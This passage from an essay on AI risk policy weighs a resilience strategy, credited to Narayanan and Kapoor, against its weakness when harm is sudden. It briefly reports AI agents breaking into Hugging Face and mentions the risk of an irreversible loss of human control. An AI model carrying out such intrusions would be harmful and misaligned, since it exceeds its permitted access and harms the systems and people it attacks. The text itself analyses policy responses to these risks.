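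Resilience also avoids much of the evidence dilemma, because it is useful even if the danger from AI turns out to be small. A hospital with secure computers would still be better protected against ordinary criminals, whereas a country that had halted AI would have suffered a needless loss. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would be difficult to enforce and would make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those companies never failing.

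Their optimism rests partly on a forecast that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when its abilities improve quickly. That would leave time to notice problems and adjust. But an attacker can use AI against hospitals that have not adopted it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were not a product anyone had adopted.

Resilience is weakest against sudden harm. A society hit by a series of frauds can improve its filters after each one. It has much less chance to learn from an engineered epidemic that spreads within weeks, since even the first Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months to develop and approve. It could not recover from an irreversible loss of human control. Stockpiles of protective equipment and networks that disconnect themselves when an attack begins can help against some sudden harms, but people need some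 foresight to choose and build these defences beforehand.

British officials now want organisations to install security updates within hours, but many hospitals run old equipment that will take years to replace. Open-weight models that can hack as well as GPT-6 Astra could be available by April 2027.
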